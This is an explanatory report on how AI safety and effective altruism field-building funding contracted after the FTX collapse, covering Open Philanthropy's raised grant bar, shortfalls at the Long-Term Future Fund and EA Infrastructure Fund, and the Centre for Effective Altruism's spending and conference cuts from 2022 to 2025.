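# Cuts to AI safety field-building and community programs in 2023

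## How people entered AI safety work in 2022, and who paid for it

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Field-building aims to increase the number and ability of people doing that work, through courses, student groups, conferences, training programs and shared offices. In 2022 a handful of philanthropic funders paid for most field-building. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in November 2022 together with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. That month the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), paused most new grants in the area. It later resumed with a higher funding bar, the minimum expected value for money it required of a grant. During 2023 several field-building programs shrank, closed or sought new funding.

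Much of the recruiting happened through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with limited resources. EA groups and conferences deal with global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. Some members are longtermists, who prioritize improving the long-run future. Open Philanthropy kept a separate longtermist budget, which in 2022 covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community.

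### From first contact to a first job

People in AI safety call the route into the field the pipeline. A newcomer would hear about AI risk, take an introductory course or join a student group, go to a conference or retreat, do some research under a mentor, and then find a job or a grant. Nobody had to follow that order, and an established machine learning researcher could skip most of the steps.

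People often first encountered AI safety through 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and ranks AI risk above other problems. Open Philanthropy gave it $3 million for marketing in June 2022. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, a review by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger, lists grants to 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and other subjects, among the main grants for growing the effective altruism community.

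At universities, funders mostly paid for students' time. Open Philanthropy launched its University Group Organizer Fellowship in 2022 and describes it as covering the hours organizers spend on a group, plus food and supplies for events. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a donor-supported fund that makes mostly small grants, covered similar expenses at Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley’s EA group & new AI Safety group 22-23 funding* records $39,000 for food, marketing and the lead student organizer's salary. Open Philanthropy also recommended $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for the Harvard AI Safety Team for one year.

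Bergal and Zabel ran this student funding at Open Philanthropy, and by August 2022 they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly. Zabel argued that month that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the cost if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median.

Conferences and retreats let students meet people who already worked on AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the large EA Global conferences and supported cheaper regional ones called EAGx, paying for venues, catering and some attendees' travel. Money was plentiful, but Bergal and Zabel still thought this step had gaps. Their list of projects that nobody was clearly responsible for included events where promising group members could meet professionals.

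Newcomers who wanted to do research under a mentor could apply to SERI MATS (later MATS), which matched applicants with established researchers, or to AI Safety Camp, a part-time, mostly online program run in small teams. Bergal, who also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), another donor-supported fund, reported a grant of $316,000 to SERI MATS in June 2022 for an eight-week program.

The last step was a salary or similar funding. The LTFF made small grants to individuals for study and independent research. Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship was more generous, giving people early in their careers two years of support at $100,000 or more a year. Julia Karbing, a 2022 fellow, had run Effective Altruism Oxford for a year and used the fellowship to start AI Safety Hub, a field-building organization.

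### EA spending and AI safety recruitment

Karbing's route from an EA group to AI safety was a common one, which makes it hard to separate AI safety funding from other EA funding. The organizer fellowship paid for groups on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality or particular causes. Open Philanthropy put the total at about $5.9 million for 2022 to 2024, spread over more than 100 places, but didn't divide it by subject. Budget headings don't reliably separate the funding either. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy listed the Harvard AI safety office under AI risk, but listed $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square under EA community growth. BlueDot's $2 million was also listed under community growth, although BlueDot taught AI safety.

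Open Philanthropy surveyed people working on the projects it valued most and asked them to divide up the credit for what had led them to that work. Bergal and Zabel reported that EA groups received 6 to 7 percent of the credit given to EA and related sources, and that two-thirds to three-quarters of this share went to student groups. Student groups therefore received about 4 to 5 percent. That average is modest, but Zabel added that a fairly large fraction of respondents gave a lot of credit to a group from their college years, so the influence seems to have been strong for some people and absent for others. The survey covered longtermist work in general and only people who had stayed in it. It does not show how many of them would have entered the work anyway.

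Zabel also doubted that EA was the best way in. Most people working on longtermist projects had come through EA-style philosophical argument, she wrote, and so they had built a recruiting path that looked like their own. Someone who met the case for AI risk afresh would probably not choose that path, and would simply try to raise awareness among the relevant groups. She wanted to pay for more student groups devoted to AI safety, of which there were then few. If she was right, a funder could close an EA group, open an AI safety group with the same money and end up with more recruits. An EA program's lost budget is therefore a loss to AI safety recruitment only to the extent that the program was producing AI safety recruits and nothing replaced it. (Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety groups directly until July 2025, when, as Kairos announced, it handed that job to Kairos, a smaller field-building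 organization.)

### The funders and the boom

Organizers could apply to five funders in 2022, but three of them drew on the same fortune. Open Philanthropy spends the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The LTFF and EAIF collected from many donors, but in 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of the LTFF's money and more than 80 percent of the EAIF's. The Future Fund spent money that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made at FTX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype.

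The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) later added up EA "meta" funding, which pays for finding good causes, raising donations, developing talent and building the community, rather than for direct work on a problem. The total rose 77 percent, from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's grants for building capacity in work on global catastrophic risks, the part closest to AI safety field-building, tripled. CEARCH's totals cover every EA cause, so they overstate the money for AI safety. They also exclude FTX, so they understate how much money people received during the boom.

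The Future Fund launched in February 2022 with a plan to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). A mid-year tally counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI and $34 million for effective altruism.

The boom changed how much people thought it was sensible to spend. In May 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described CEA's first office, a basement where lunch was baguettes and plain hummus. MacAskill (2022) argued in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* that frugality had become less valuable, and that it had become more valuable to save time and build projects that could absorb a lot of money. He thought community-building had especially high returns, since by his count the movement had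 raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million spent, a ratio of 150 to 1. That count included the FTX fortune, but he said the ratio looked very good even without it. He also warned that total funding could fall a lot "if FTX crashes".

This makes 2022 an awkward baseline for measuring cuts. A program that returned to its 2021 budget in 2023 had a steep cut compared with 2022, but none compared with 2021.

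### November 2022 to January 2023

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022. Their open letter warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but after FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI risk and EA community growth. The pause didn't apply to existing commitments, and small, urgent grants that looked clearly good enough could still go through. He expected the bar for funding to rise because former FTX grantees would now be applying to Open Philanthropy, the longtermist community was growing, and the stock market had fallen, Meta shares in particular. Moskovitz and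 Tuna still held part of their wealth in Meta, Facebook's parent company, though a smaller part than some outsiders assumed. Berger later wrote that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022.

The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023) announced the new bar on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. After ranking its past grants, Open Philanthropy estimated that about 55 percent of the longtermist dollars it had granted over the previous 18 months would have cleared the new bar. Karnofsky still expected its total longtermist funding to be flat or up in the coming years. The bar could rise without a budget cut because it depends on how many good applicants are competing for the money as well as on how much money there is.

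A hypothetical example shows how the two contractions compounded. Suppose a funder has 100 applicants and can afford to fund the best 60. A second funder then closes, and 50 of its grantees apply to the first. With the same budget, the success rate drops from 60 percent to 40 percent, and a group that ranked 55th may now rank 80th and get nothing. If falling assets also reduce the budget to 50 grants, only one applicant in three succeeds. A group could therefore lose its funding even if it had never received money from FTX.

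The groups that had relied on FTX were in a worse position. They needed a new funder at short notice, and Open Philanthropy, the obvious choice, had just become harder to persuade. The LTFF and EAIF were alternatives, but both relied on Open Philanthropy for funding themselves. Open Philanthropy partly offset the harm by opening a program for Future Fund grantees affected by FTX's collapse.

### Four ways to lose money

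Organizations that reported a "funding cut" in 2023 could mean quite different things by it.

A Reuters investigation, summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI (2023)), found that researchers at top universities were left without funds the Future Fund had promised them. These losses came suddenly and could hit projects already under way that had hired staff because of the promise. They are also easy to miss in the records, since a list of awards made before the collapse still includes the full grant.

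Others asked a funder to renew a grant and were refused. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to refuse more renewals than usual, but said it generally tried to give organizations time to plan when it ended their funding. Refusals usually leave no public trace, so an outsider who finds no new grant in the database cannot tell whether the funder said no, the organizers never applied, or they had already decided to stop.

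A smaller renewal is even harder to spot, because the database lists it as a new grant. Karnofsky had said in November that Open Philanthropy might give less to some projects than it once would have. When it reviewed past grants, it sometimes judged the first million dollars to a project separately from the next million, which it might value much less. A program funded on that basis could keep its core staff but lose its travel budget, its second office or its planned expansion.

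The last kind of loss involved money that grantees had already received. A bankrupt estate can demand the return of certain payments made before the bankruptcy (a clawback), and payments from the final 90 days were the most at risk. Many Future Fund grantees therefore stopped spending their grants, so an organization could have a year's budget in the bank and be unable to use it for payroll. According to ABI, some tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. CEARCH left FTX out of its totals because of clawbacks, reasoning that the grants had worked more like loans.

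## What funders' decisions and grant records show

In March 2022, Open Philanthropy's longtermist movement-building team thought committed people's time was scarcer than money. Its staff were spending less time judging whether proposals met the bar for funding and more time creating new projects to fund. By January 2023, Open Philanthropy had adopted a rule that would have ruled out nearly half of its recent longtermist funding.

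### How Open Philanthropy set its new bar

Karnofsky called the procedure messy and pragmatic in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Each team leader ranked the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. When comparing two grants, they put the one they would keep if they could make only one higher. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders. The exercise also included some grants made by FTX-linked funders. The rankings combined rough estimates of impact with grantmakers' intuition.

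Open Philanthropy then needed a yearly budget to compare with the ranking, so it estimated how much it could spend each year if it used up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a real return of r, a funder can spend a fixed share of the starting sum every year for n years, and that share is r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). At a 5 percent return, this is about 8 percent a year over 20 years and 5.5 percent over 50. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30 to 50 percent of all Open Philanthropy's money. Longtermist work had received about 30 percent up to the end of 2022.

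The last step was to divide the ranked grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1, and add up the cost of funding everything down to each tier. Open Philanthropy decided to fund tier 4 and better, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40 percent of its past longtermist dollars had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent to tier 5 or better. The 55 percent estimate is the midpoint of those two figures.

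These percentages show how a new rule would apply to old grants, not a 45 percent budget cut. Karnofsky still expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise. Across all causes, Open Philanthropy planned to give $700 million in 2023, up from $650 million.

The starting budget was also cautious. Karnofsky wrote that even if spending roughly doubled, the capital would last about 20 years. In the 5 percent example, that puts starting spending near 4 percent a year, low enough for the capital to last indefinitely. Open Philanthropy had less money than a year earlier, but it was not running out, and it was leaving room to fund the good opportunities it expected over the next few years.

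None of this shows how field-building ranked, because the percentages combine AI risk, biosecurity and community growth, and Karnofsky did not publish the tiers. People at two grantees, Rethink Priorities and Lightcone Infrastructure, said they would be happy for Open Philanthropy to publish their tiers. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said the lack of detail made its staff more hesitant to start organizations that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams. Karnofsky encouraged people to apply if in doubt, because strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances. His advice and the Charity Entrepreneurship comment suggest that a higher bar can deter people from starting projects or applying for grants.

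### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2021 to 2025

The simplest way to build a yearly series is to add up the grants in Open Philanthropy's database by award date under the heading "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", later renamed "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". This misses some field-building grants that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk, such as a $2.5 million grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI titled "AI Field Building". Finding such grants requires searching the AI risk heading for titles that mention training, mentoring, student groups or career support.

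A copy of Open Philanthropy's grants database from before the program was renamed lists 44 community-growth grants with 2022 award dates, worth $72.5 million. The true total was probably higher, since Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and never publishes others. The database lists another $7.7 million of field-building grants under AI risk, including about $5.1 million for MATS. The $7.7 million excludes $2.3 million for two policy training programs, which a broader definition of field-building would include.

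Only $9.7 million of the $80.2 million, or 12 percent, went to programs that were recognizably about AI safety. That figure combines the grants filed under AI risk with BlueDot's $2 million, the only clear case under community growth. The rest included support for student organizers and for the LTFF, which also brought people into AI safety, so at least 12 percent of the money helped recruitment. It also included $12.7 million that the LTFF, the EAIF and their parent organization, EA Funds, could grant to others. Adding those funds' own grants to the series would count that money twice.

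CEARCH's analysis is the best evidence of how funding changed between years. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building grants tripled in 2022, then fell by about a third in 2023, to twice their 2021 level. EA meta funding from all the funders CEARCH counted fell by 39 percent in 2023, to $117 million. The drop is compatible with Karnofsky's forecast because he was predicting total longtermist spending, which also covers research and policy work and could hold steady while field-building shrank.

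*Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and SFF and adjusted the amounts for inflation. A commenter calculated from these figures that meta funding was 21 percent lower in 2024 than in 2022. CEARCH found a larger fall for 2023 alone. Funding may have partly recovered in 2024, or the two analyses may have defined "meta" differently.

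The 2025 records are too incomplete to calculate a total. The analysis first suggested that EA funding had been falling steadily since 2022. Its author withdrew that conclusion after commenters supplied missing data, including evidence that Open Philanthropy's database might lack up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

Even so, the grants that do appear look very different from those of 2022. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Ten awards from March to June 2025 in its list *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* total $37.1 million. BlueDot received $25.6 million of that, almost 13 times its 2022 grant, and FAR.AI received $6.65 million for AI field-building. Seven of the ten grants, and 97 percent of the money, went to AI safety programs. Excluding BlueDot, the share of the money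 was 89 percent. Ten grants are a small sample, but the contrast with 2022 is large enough to suggest that Open Philanthropy had moved its field-building money toward programs devoted to AI safety.

| Year | Open Philanthropy capacity building, 2021 = 1 (CEARCH) | EA meta funding, all funders counted | Sums from individual grant records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | $109 million (CEARCH) | No reliable sum |
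| 2022 | About 3 | $193 million (CEARCH) | At least $72.5 million, plus $7.7 million filed under AI risk |
| 2023 | About 2 | $117 million (CEARCH) | No reliable sum |
| 2024 | No figure | 21 percent below 2022 (*Historical EA funding data*) | No reliable sum |
| 2025 | No figure | Incomplete | $37.1 million in ten grants, March to June |

### Reading the award dates

The table lists grants by the year Open Philanthropy awarded them, but programs often spent the money later. Five community-growth grants worth $15.3 million, 21 percent of the year's total, have award dates in December 2022, when most new commitments were on hold. The largest was $11.4 million in general support for the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that housed CEA. The pause had exceptions, but it can't be detected from award dates alone. In Good Ventures' records, a grant to Rethink Priorities for animal welfare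 research has "2023" in its title and an award date of January 2024.

Large grants distort the series too. Open Philanthropy recorded $23.2 million for an event venue as a single grant, almost a third of the 2022 community-growth figure, although the building could host events for many years. A $3.1 million entry for the University Organizer Fellowship is dated September 2022, the start of an academic year that ran into 2023. Some programs could therefore spend 2022 money through much of 2023 and be affected by a cut only when they needed a renewal.

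Small recipients can disappear from the public records. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page, the program has made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million since it began. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* had only 2,161 entries for all causes combined, probably because it groups recipients that the program counts separately. Student organizers, for instance, share one entry, so the database would not show whether a particular student group had lost its stipend.

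A grant can mark the end of support. In April 2025, Good Ventures recorded a $916,374 grant titled "Exit Grant" to Non-Trivial, which had received about $1 million in 2022. Anyone adding up the grants in the database would count this one as new support for field-building.

A promising program could also have gone without a grant because nobody had time to investigate it. In September 2023, all of Open Philanthropy's teams working on AI were short of staff, and only one grantmaker focused mainly on technical AI safety.

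### The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund

Open Philanthropy's database lists only the grants it made. The two smaller funds also published application figures, which give some idea of how many applicants they rejected.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) first raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, because less money was available for longtermist projects overall. The new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year, based on the fund's own ratings. Applications were also rising, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023.

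By 3 July 2023 the LTFF had just under $1 million in reserve, enough for about one month of grants. It raised its bar for funding a second time, this time because it was worried about running out of cash, and put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 percent of the grants that still met the bar. Some applicants did not know about the hold. One had applied in late April and emailed twice, but had heard nothing four months later. The fund expected to make several of the delayed grants eventually, but a person who needed a salary to stay in research might not have been able to wait.

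In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded about 196 of 911 applications, or 22 percent, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) funded about 121 of 492, or 25 percent. The fund manager who gave these numbers warned that they were rough. They count as failures applications that were withdrawn or passed to other funders, and some that were unrelated to the funds' work. The LTFF's success rate had fallen from earlier years, partly because its bar was higher and it received more spam.

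Success rates are a poor guide to how strict a funder is. The Future Fund accepted only about 4 percent of applications in 2022 because it attracted a huge number of applicants. Money was plentiful then, and its bar was, if anything, lower than the LTFF's in 2023. The 28 percent figure is better evidence of a higher bar, since it comes from applying two standards to the same set of grants.

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) asked the public for money. Linch (2023), a manager of the LTFF, calculated how far short each fund would fall over the next six months. The LTFF wanted $6.2 million, made up of $1 million a month for grants and a total of $200,000 for running costs. It expected about $700,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 donated, which would bring the total to $2.1 million and leave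 a shortfall of $4.1 million. The EAIF wanted $5 million and expected $1.2 million after matching, a shortfall of $3.8 million.

These shortfalls are measured against what the funds wanted to spend. The LTFF wanted to spend about as much as it had the year before, when it paid out $12 million. The EAIF had paid out $13 million in 2022 and now wanted to grant $800,000 a month, about a quarter less. Its target was lower because it counted only the share of its past spending that it thought would meet Open Philanthropy's bar for community building. The EAIF's shortfall therefore leaves out part of its contraction.

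The matching offer replaced Open Philanthropy's fixed grants to the funds. It ran for six months and was worth up to $3.5 million to each fund. Both organizations wanted the funds to become more independent. Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, and Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, also worked at Open Philanthropy, and both stepped down as chairs. According to Zabel, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants. For the field as a whole, the match therefore mostly redirected existing money, and the new money was what donors gave.

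The appeal largely rescued the LTFF, which gave most of its money to work on AI risk, but did much less for the EAIF, which supported EA groups and projects. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million and the EAIF about $500,000, which matching increased to $3.3 million and $1.5 million. Linch no longer considered either fund very short of money, though the LTFF was still about $450,000 a month below its target and the EAIF about $550,000. By 21 December LTFF donors had used up the full $3.5 million match, while EAIF donors had drawn only $1.3 million in matching funds, with about a month left. Including the donations themselves, the EAIF had raised roughly $2 million of the $5 million it wanted.

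The LTFF's shortage of money mattered most to people near the end of the pipeline. Oliver Habryka, another of its managers, said many of the grants it lacked the money to make were for SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun in the program. He considered these applications urgent and better than usual. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the LTFF was on course to support. Their comments appeared in a fundraising appeal, so they warrant some caution. Habryka's carry more weight because he also said he had reservations about the LTFF and had not been raising money for it publicly.

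Some of these applicants could apply to other funders. SFF gave about $21 million in the first half of 2023, compared with roughly $18 million in all of 2022, and several new grantmakers opened during the year. One of them, Lightspeed Grants, had about $5 million to give and received around 600 applications. Much of its money, like SFF's, came from Tallinn.

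## The Centre for Effective Altruism's accounts and conferences

CEA's finances were more secure than those of most LTFF applicants. Open Philanthropy supplied about 80 percent of its funding in 2023, and late that year CEA had enough money, in hand or promised, to last until June 2024. It still cut its spending two years in a row, and much of the reduction came from conferences.

### How much CEA spent

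CEA spent $6.9 million in 2021. For 2023 it budgeted $31.4 million, following plans it had made before FTX collapsed. Almost half of that, $15.4 million, was for events, and $6.9 million was for groups and online courses. CEA later reported spending $25.1 million in 2023, about 20 percent less than it had budgeted.

CEA gave no spending total for 2022, but it said it was spending $4.8 million to $5.8 million less in 2023 than the year before. Adding that to the $25.1 million for 2023 puts 2022 spending at $29.9 million to $30.9 million, which implies a cut of 16 to 19 percent. The true percentage could be slightly different because the figures are rounded and CEA gave the range before 2023 had ended.

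CEA's next cut, in 2024, was at least as large. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026 reports a reduction of another $5.9 million, or 24 percent, which would leave spending of about $19.2 million. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 2025 that imply a 2024 total of about $20.4 million and a cut of 19 percent. The two sources may define spending differently. On either figure, CEA spent about a third less in 2024 than in 2022.

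| Year | CEA spending | Change from the year before | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 million | No figure | 24, excluding an operations team that later left CEA |
| 2022 | $29.9–30.9 million (inferred) | More than quadrupled | 37 core staff at year end |
| 2023 | $25.1 million | Down 16–19 percent (inferred) | 37 core staff late in the year |
| 2024 | $19.2–20.4 million (inferred) | Down 19–24 percent | 34 in January, then more than 20 hires |
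| 2025 | $20.5 million, excluding newly added operations | Up 0.4 percent (Li and colleagues) | No figure |

Even after both cuts, CEA was spending almost three times as much as in 2021. But 2021 is a poor baseline because of the pandemic. CEA held one in-person EA Global that year and no EAGx conferences, compared with three EA Globals and at least nine EAGx events in 2023, so the increase mostly reflects the return of in-person conferences. 2022 is also a poor baseline, because it was the peak of the boom.

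CEA saved money by cutting costs other than staff. It had 37 core staff both at the end of 2022 and in late 2023, when they accounted for only about a fifth of its costs. It postponed hiring while it looked for a new chief executive, and it had no plans to replace several people who had left the team running the EA Forum, its online discussion site. In 2024 it hired more than 20 people. Staff costs rose from 21 percent of spending to 28 percent, but because total spending had fallen, the dollar amount rose only from about $5.3 million to between $5.4 million and $5.7 million.

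### The filed accounts

Effective Ventures, which housed CEA, had one charity in Britain and another in the United States. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* shows that CEA's British spending rose by 21 percent, from £10.3 million in the year to June 2022 to £12.4 million in the year to June 2023. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) shows a fall of 35 percent, to £8.1 million, in the year to June 2024.

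The rise is consistent with a cut in 2023, because the year to June 2023 includes the last six months of 2022. The fall came in the 12 months from July 2023, which fits CEA's description of two successive cuts. The accounts cannot confirm the totals, though, because £12.4 million (about $15 million at $1.20 to the pound) is only a little over half of what CEA was spending worldwide, and CEA also moved money between the two charities. In the year to June 2023, it gave £3.3 million of its British funds to two other Effective Ventures projects and received the same value in the United States.

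The accounts show that in the year to June 2023 the British charity received £2.8 million from the FTX Foundation and £39.0 million from Open Philanthropy. These sums cover all its projects, including 80,000 Hours, so CEA's own share is unknown. But at least in Britain, Open Philanthropy's decisions mattered far more than the loss of FTX. CEA was cutting to stay within its expected income. Its British reserves, held by Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), rose slightly in the year to June 2024, to £7.0 million.

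CEA had not expected to cut so deeply. In late 2023, it thought its 2024 budget would start at between $28.2 million and $32.2 million, and told donors it might be $3.6 million short. That figure used the low end of the range and assumed that Open Philanthropy would pay 80 percent and other established donors $2 million. CEA then spent about 30 percent less than the low end and still kept most of its programs running, so donors would have been wrong to read the $3.6 million as the amount it needed to keep them going.

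### What CEA cut at its conferences

Late in 2022, CEA's events team warned that it would probably have to spend less, for much the same reasons Karnofsky gave for the higher bar. It said that attendees should plan on paying for their own travel and that CEA would probably no longer serve all three meals every day. CEA might also go back to unpaid volunteers, after paying its helpers at the previous two EA Globals, and it might charge people with higher incomes more or limit the number of places.

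*EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023* announced cuts to some meals and to most travel grants. Over 2023, CEA reduced the number of meals at each conference from five or six to about three, offered fewer kinds of snacks, and recorded fewer talks. In 2024 it raised the standard ticket price from about $200 to $500, though students, people on low incomes and some mentors could still pay less.

The London conference in May 2023 cost about £2 million, including travel grants. The venue and catering accounted for £1.27 million of that, so they were the obvious places to save. Few venues can hold 1,500 people, and most of those require customers to use the venue's caterers. For its Boston conference in October 2023, CEA expected to pay $550,000 for three meals and a few snacks and drinks. Serving every meal would have cost about $1 million. Audiovisual companies also charged $1,000 to rent out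 one laptop for a week.

In 2022 and 2023, each EA Global conference cost between $2 million and $3.6 million, or about $1,500 to $2,500 per person. The 2022 San Francisco conference was the most expensive. These figures exclude CEA's salaries, software and office space, which would add about 25 percent. EAGx conferences were much cheaper, at $300 to $900 per person, partly because their organizers could often use university buildings.

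The savings took time because CEA had booked its Bay Area and London venues for 2023 before FTX collapsed, though it booked Boston afterwards. Eli Nathan, who worked on EA Global, said the team had checked whether Boston was still worth holding and decided it was, but he regretted not thinking about it harder.

CEA had more freedom to cut conference costs in 2024. According to its *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*, the average cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to about $1,600, and every EA Global cost less than $1.5 million. In London, CEA spent $800,000 on the venue and catering, down from $1.7 million, for almost as many people. In Boston, it used the same venue as the year before and saved more than $260,000 on food and drink, partly by dropping dinner on Saturday and Sunday. Cutting one stage there saved another $55,000, and only a couple of people complained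 in the feedback survey about too few talks.

Attendees also paid more, with their contributions rising from about $282,000 to $675,000, or from 4.7 percent of costs to 16 percent. After subtracting that money, the cost per attendee fell by about $600, from $1,900 to $1,300. A third of that improvement came from charging people more, and the rest from spending less. The average contribution in 2024 was about $235, less than half the standard price, so many people must have paid a reduced rate.

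The same percentages imply that EA Global cost about $6.0 million in 2023 and $4.2 million in 2024. That $1.8 million saving is less than a third of the $5.9 million CEA cut that year. CEA said most of the savings came from events, so either its other events also saved a good deal or the percentages leave out some of EA Global's costs. The cost of EAGx conferences after ticket income fell from about $845 to $580 per person, while the number of conferences rose from 10 to 11.

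Attendees seemed to like the cheaper conferences about as much. CEA asks them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they are to recommend EA Global to a friend. The average was 9.02 in 2022 and about 8.8 in 2024, which was higher than in 2023. Only a minority of attendees answered in 2022, and the survey did not include people who could no longer afford to come.

### Attendance in 2023 and 2024

About 1,300 to 1,500 people attended each of the three EA Globals in 2022. CEA expected about 1,000 at each one in 2023 because it was paying for less travel, but about 1,500 people came to the London conference, more than the year before. The Bay Area conference in February 2023 was smaller than the San Francisco conference it replaced.

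The charity's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much smaller the Bay Area conference was. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) counted 5,484 people at EA Global conferences in the year to June 2023, which included San Francisco and Washington in 2022 and the Bay Area and London in 2023. If each of the 2022 conferences had 1,300 to 1,500 people, the two in 2023 together had about 2,500 to 2,900. London had 1,500 of those, which leaves roughly 1,000 to 1,400 for the Bay Area.

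*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) compared conferences before and after the collapse, but its author found it hard to draw conclusions. Both EA Globals had changed venue, so their capacity may have changed too. The San Francisco conference was in July, while the Bay Area one was in February. Less travel funding was also available. Berlin was the only EAGx conference held both before and after the collapse. Its attendance dropped considerably in 2023, but the organizers had a smaller budget and had to limit its size.

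Applications would be a better measure of interest than attendance, because CEA selects who can attend. The author asked CEA for the numbers and got no response. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, said in April 2023 that he had heard applications seemed unaffected. This is secondhand, but it fits the London figures, since if demand had collapsed, CEA would have had to admit people it would previously have rejected to fill its London conference.

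Attendance fell more clearly in 2024. The three EA Globals had 2,870 attendees in total, compared with about 3,900 to 4,500 in 2022. London had about 1,400, so the two American conferences had about 1,470 between them, roughly half as many as in 2022. Part of that drop was deliberate, because CEA had designed the 2024 Bay Area conference for people working on global catastrophic risks. The absence of people working on other causes, such as malaria, would reduce attendance without being a loss to AI safety.

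The cut to travel grants is the one most likely to have changed who attended the conferences. In late 2023, CEA thought it could usefully spend another $295,000 a year on these grants. The average grant was $1,100 for an EA Global and $350 for an EAGx, so the money would have paid for about 270 people to attend an EA Global or 840 to attend an EAGx. This suggests roughly how many potential attendees were missing out, but the estimate is CEA's own and comes from a fundraising appeal.

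Several Australians applied for 2022 EA Globals about 90 days ahead but heard back only 30 to 40 days before the conference, when flights had become more expensive. A grant had made up for the delay. For 2023, CEA introduced a single application for all three EA Globals so that people could book earlier.

Some people worried that higher prices would keep out newcomers, who might not know whether a conference was worth $500. One commenter suggested a discount for first-time attendees. Another replied that EAGx conferences were about as useful to newcomers and cost around a third as much to run. If that is right, losing a place at EA Global mattered less to newcomers with an EAGx nearby than to those in countries without one.

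### Catastrophic-risk events and the return to growth

CEA's choice of subject for the 2024 Bay Area conference reflected its funding. Most of its money came from funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, who wanted more people working on catastrophic risks. Ben West, CEA's interim managing director, knew of no case in which Open Philanthropy had asked CEA to stop an activity because it had too little to do with those risks. But Open Philanthropy had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and CEA could then run them only if it found another donor.

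The events team also wanted to try conferences on single causes, and the Bay Area events had always attracted many people in AI safety. The 2024 program covered AI, biological risks and nuclear security. In follow-up surveys, one attendee reported applying for jobs after conversations there and receiving an offer to be chief operating officer of a small AI safety field-building organization. Another had joined an AI safety fellowship after meeting its research manager. Only about 5 to 10 percent of attendees answer these surveys, and CEA chose which stories to publish, so these examples don't establish how often conferences lead to such outcomes.

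CEA did not repeat the experiment in 2025. It had decided to build a community around effective altruism's general principles. A large majority of the 2024 attendees also said they would have come to an ordinary EA Global anyway, so the specialized program had attracted few extra people. CEA kept a smaller invitation-only event, the Summit on Existential Security, mainly for people who already worked on these risks or were starting to lead work on them. It grew from 168 attendees in 2023 to 213 in 2024.

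By 2025 the conferences were growing again. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports 1,596 attendees in June, the most at any EA Global, at a cost of about $850 each after ticket income. CEA had also become better at directing its travel support. People used about 98 percent of what it approved for London, compared with 70 to 75 percent in the past. In October CEA moved its East Coast conference to New York.

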